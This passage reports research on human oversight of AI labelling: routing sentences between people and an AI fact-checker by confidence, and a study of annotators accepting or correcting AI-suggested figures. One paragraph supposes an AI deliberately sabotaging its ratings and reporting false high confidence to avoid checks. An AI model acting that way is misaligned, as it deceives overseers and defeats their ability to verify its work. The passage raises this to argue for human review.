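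The gold labels were human judgements too. If 2% of them were wrong, about 38 sentences would be mislabelled, more than the roughly 30 by which routing improved on the AI. Random mistakes would matter little for the comparison, but trained fact-checkers and ordinary annotators may be misled by the same sources. Any shared mistake would count in the annotators' favour and against an AI that got the sentence right. Shared mistakes are most likely on difficult sentences, the ones where people appeared to beat the AI.

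A project for spring 2026, described on the funding website Manifund, aimed to extend confidence-based routing to detecting harm in AI conversations. The plan was to use harder tasks, on which people and AI systems each score below 70%, including some made by tampering with existing examples.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a newer fact-checker would probably be more accurate and leave fewer sentences on which people do better. Jain and colleagues still expect human judgement to remain useful, partly because a more capable AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings, in which case its accuracy on past tests would be a poor reason to trust it. Routing by the AI's own confidence would not protect against this, since the AI could report high confidence to keep people from checking its ratings.

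### When annotators correct a suggested label

Many companies use a simpler arrangement, in which an AI proposes a label for every item and a person accepts or corrects it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 American participants from Prolific. Each saw ten tables from company reports, with a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and had to decide whether the number was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect greenhouse gas emissions along a company's supply chain.)

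The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, so they could control which ones were wrong. They based the suggestions on errors that language models had made on similar tables. They measured accuracy on the last seven tables, of which four had a wrong suggestion and three a correct one.

Half the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) present as one of their two main findings in the journal version. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others) because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. This still matters to a developer who mainly worries about false acceptance, since requiring more work after a rejection gives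 annotators a reason to approve. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

Attitudes to AI were more strongly related to performance. Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate, and this pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

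This does not mean that a company should hire sceptics, because more than half of the suggestions in the test were wrong, which favours suspicious annotators. Suppose a sceptic wrongly accepts 25% of bad suggestions and wrongly rejects 25% of good ones, while a more trusting annotator wrongly accepts 35% and wrongly rejects 20%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would be right 75% of the time and the trusting annotator about 71%. If only 12% of the suggestions were wrong, as with DeepMind's fact-checker, the sceptic would still be right 75% of the time, but the trusting annotator would be right 78% of the time. The sceptic would then be the better choice only if accepting a falsehood does more harm than rejecting a true statement.

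The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this had no clear effect on how they treated the remaining suggestions. People would have had to notice the early errors themselves to become warier. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that people kept trusting advisers that were always wrong unless they saw the correct answers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no meaningful difference.

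The study had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work by Fort and Sagot in which errors were more systematic when annotators corrected suggested labels than when they labeled from scratch. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of such labels, because the annotators all saw the same suggestions.

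People caught some kinds of wrong suggestions far more often than others. They caught 82% of those with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those that gave a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those that required applying the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. For one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.
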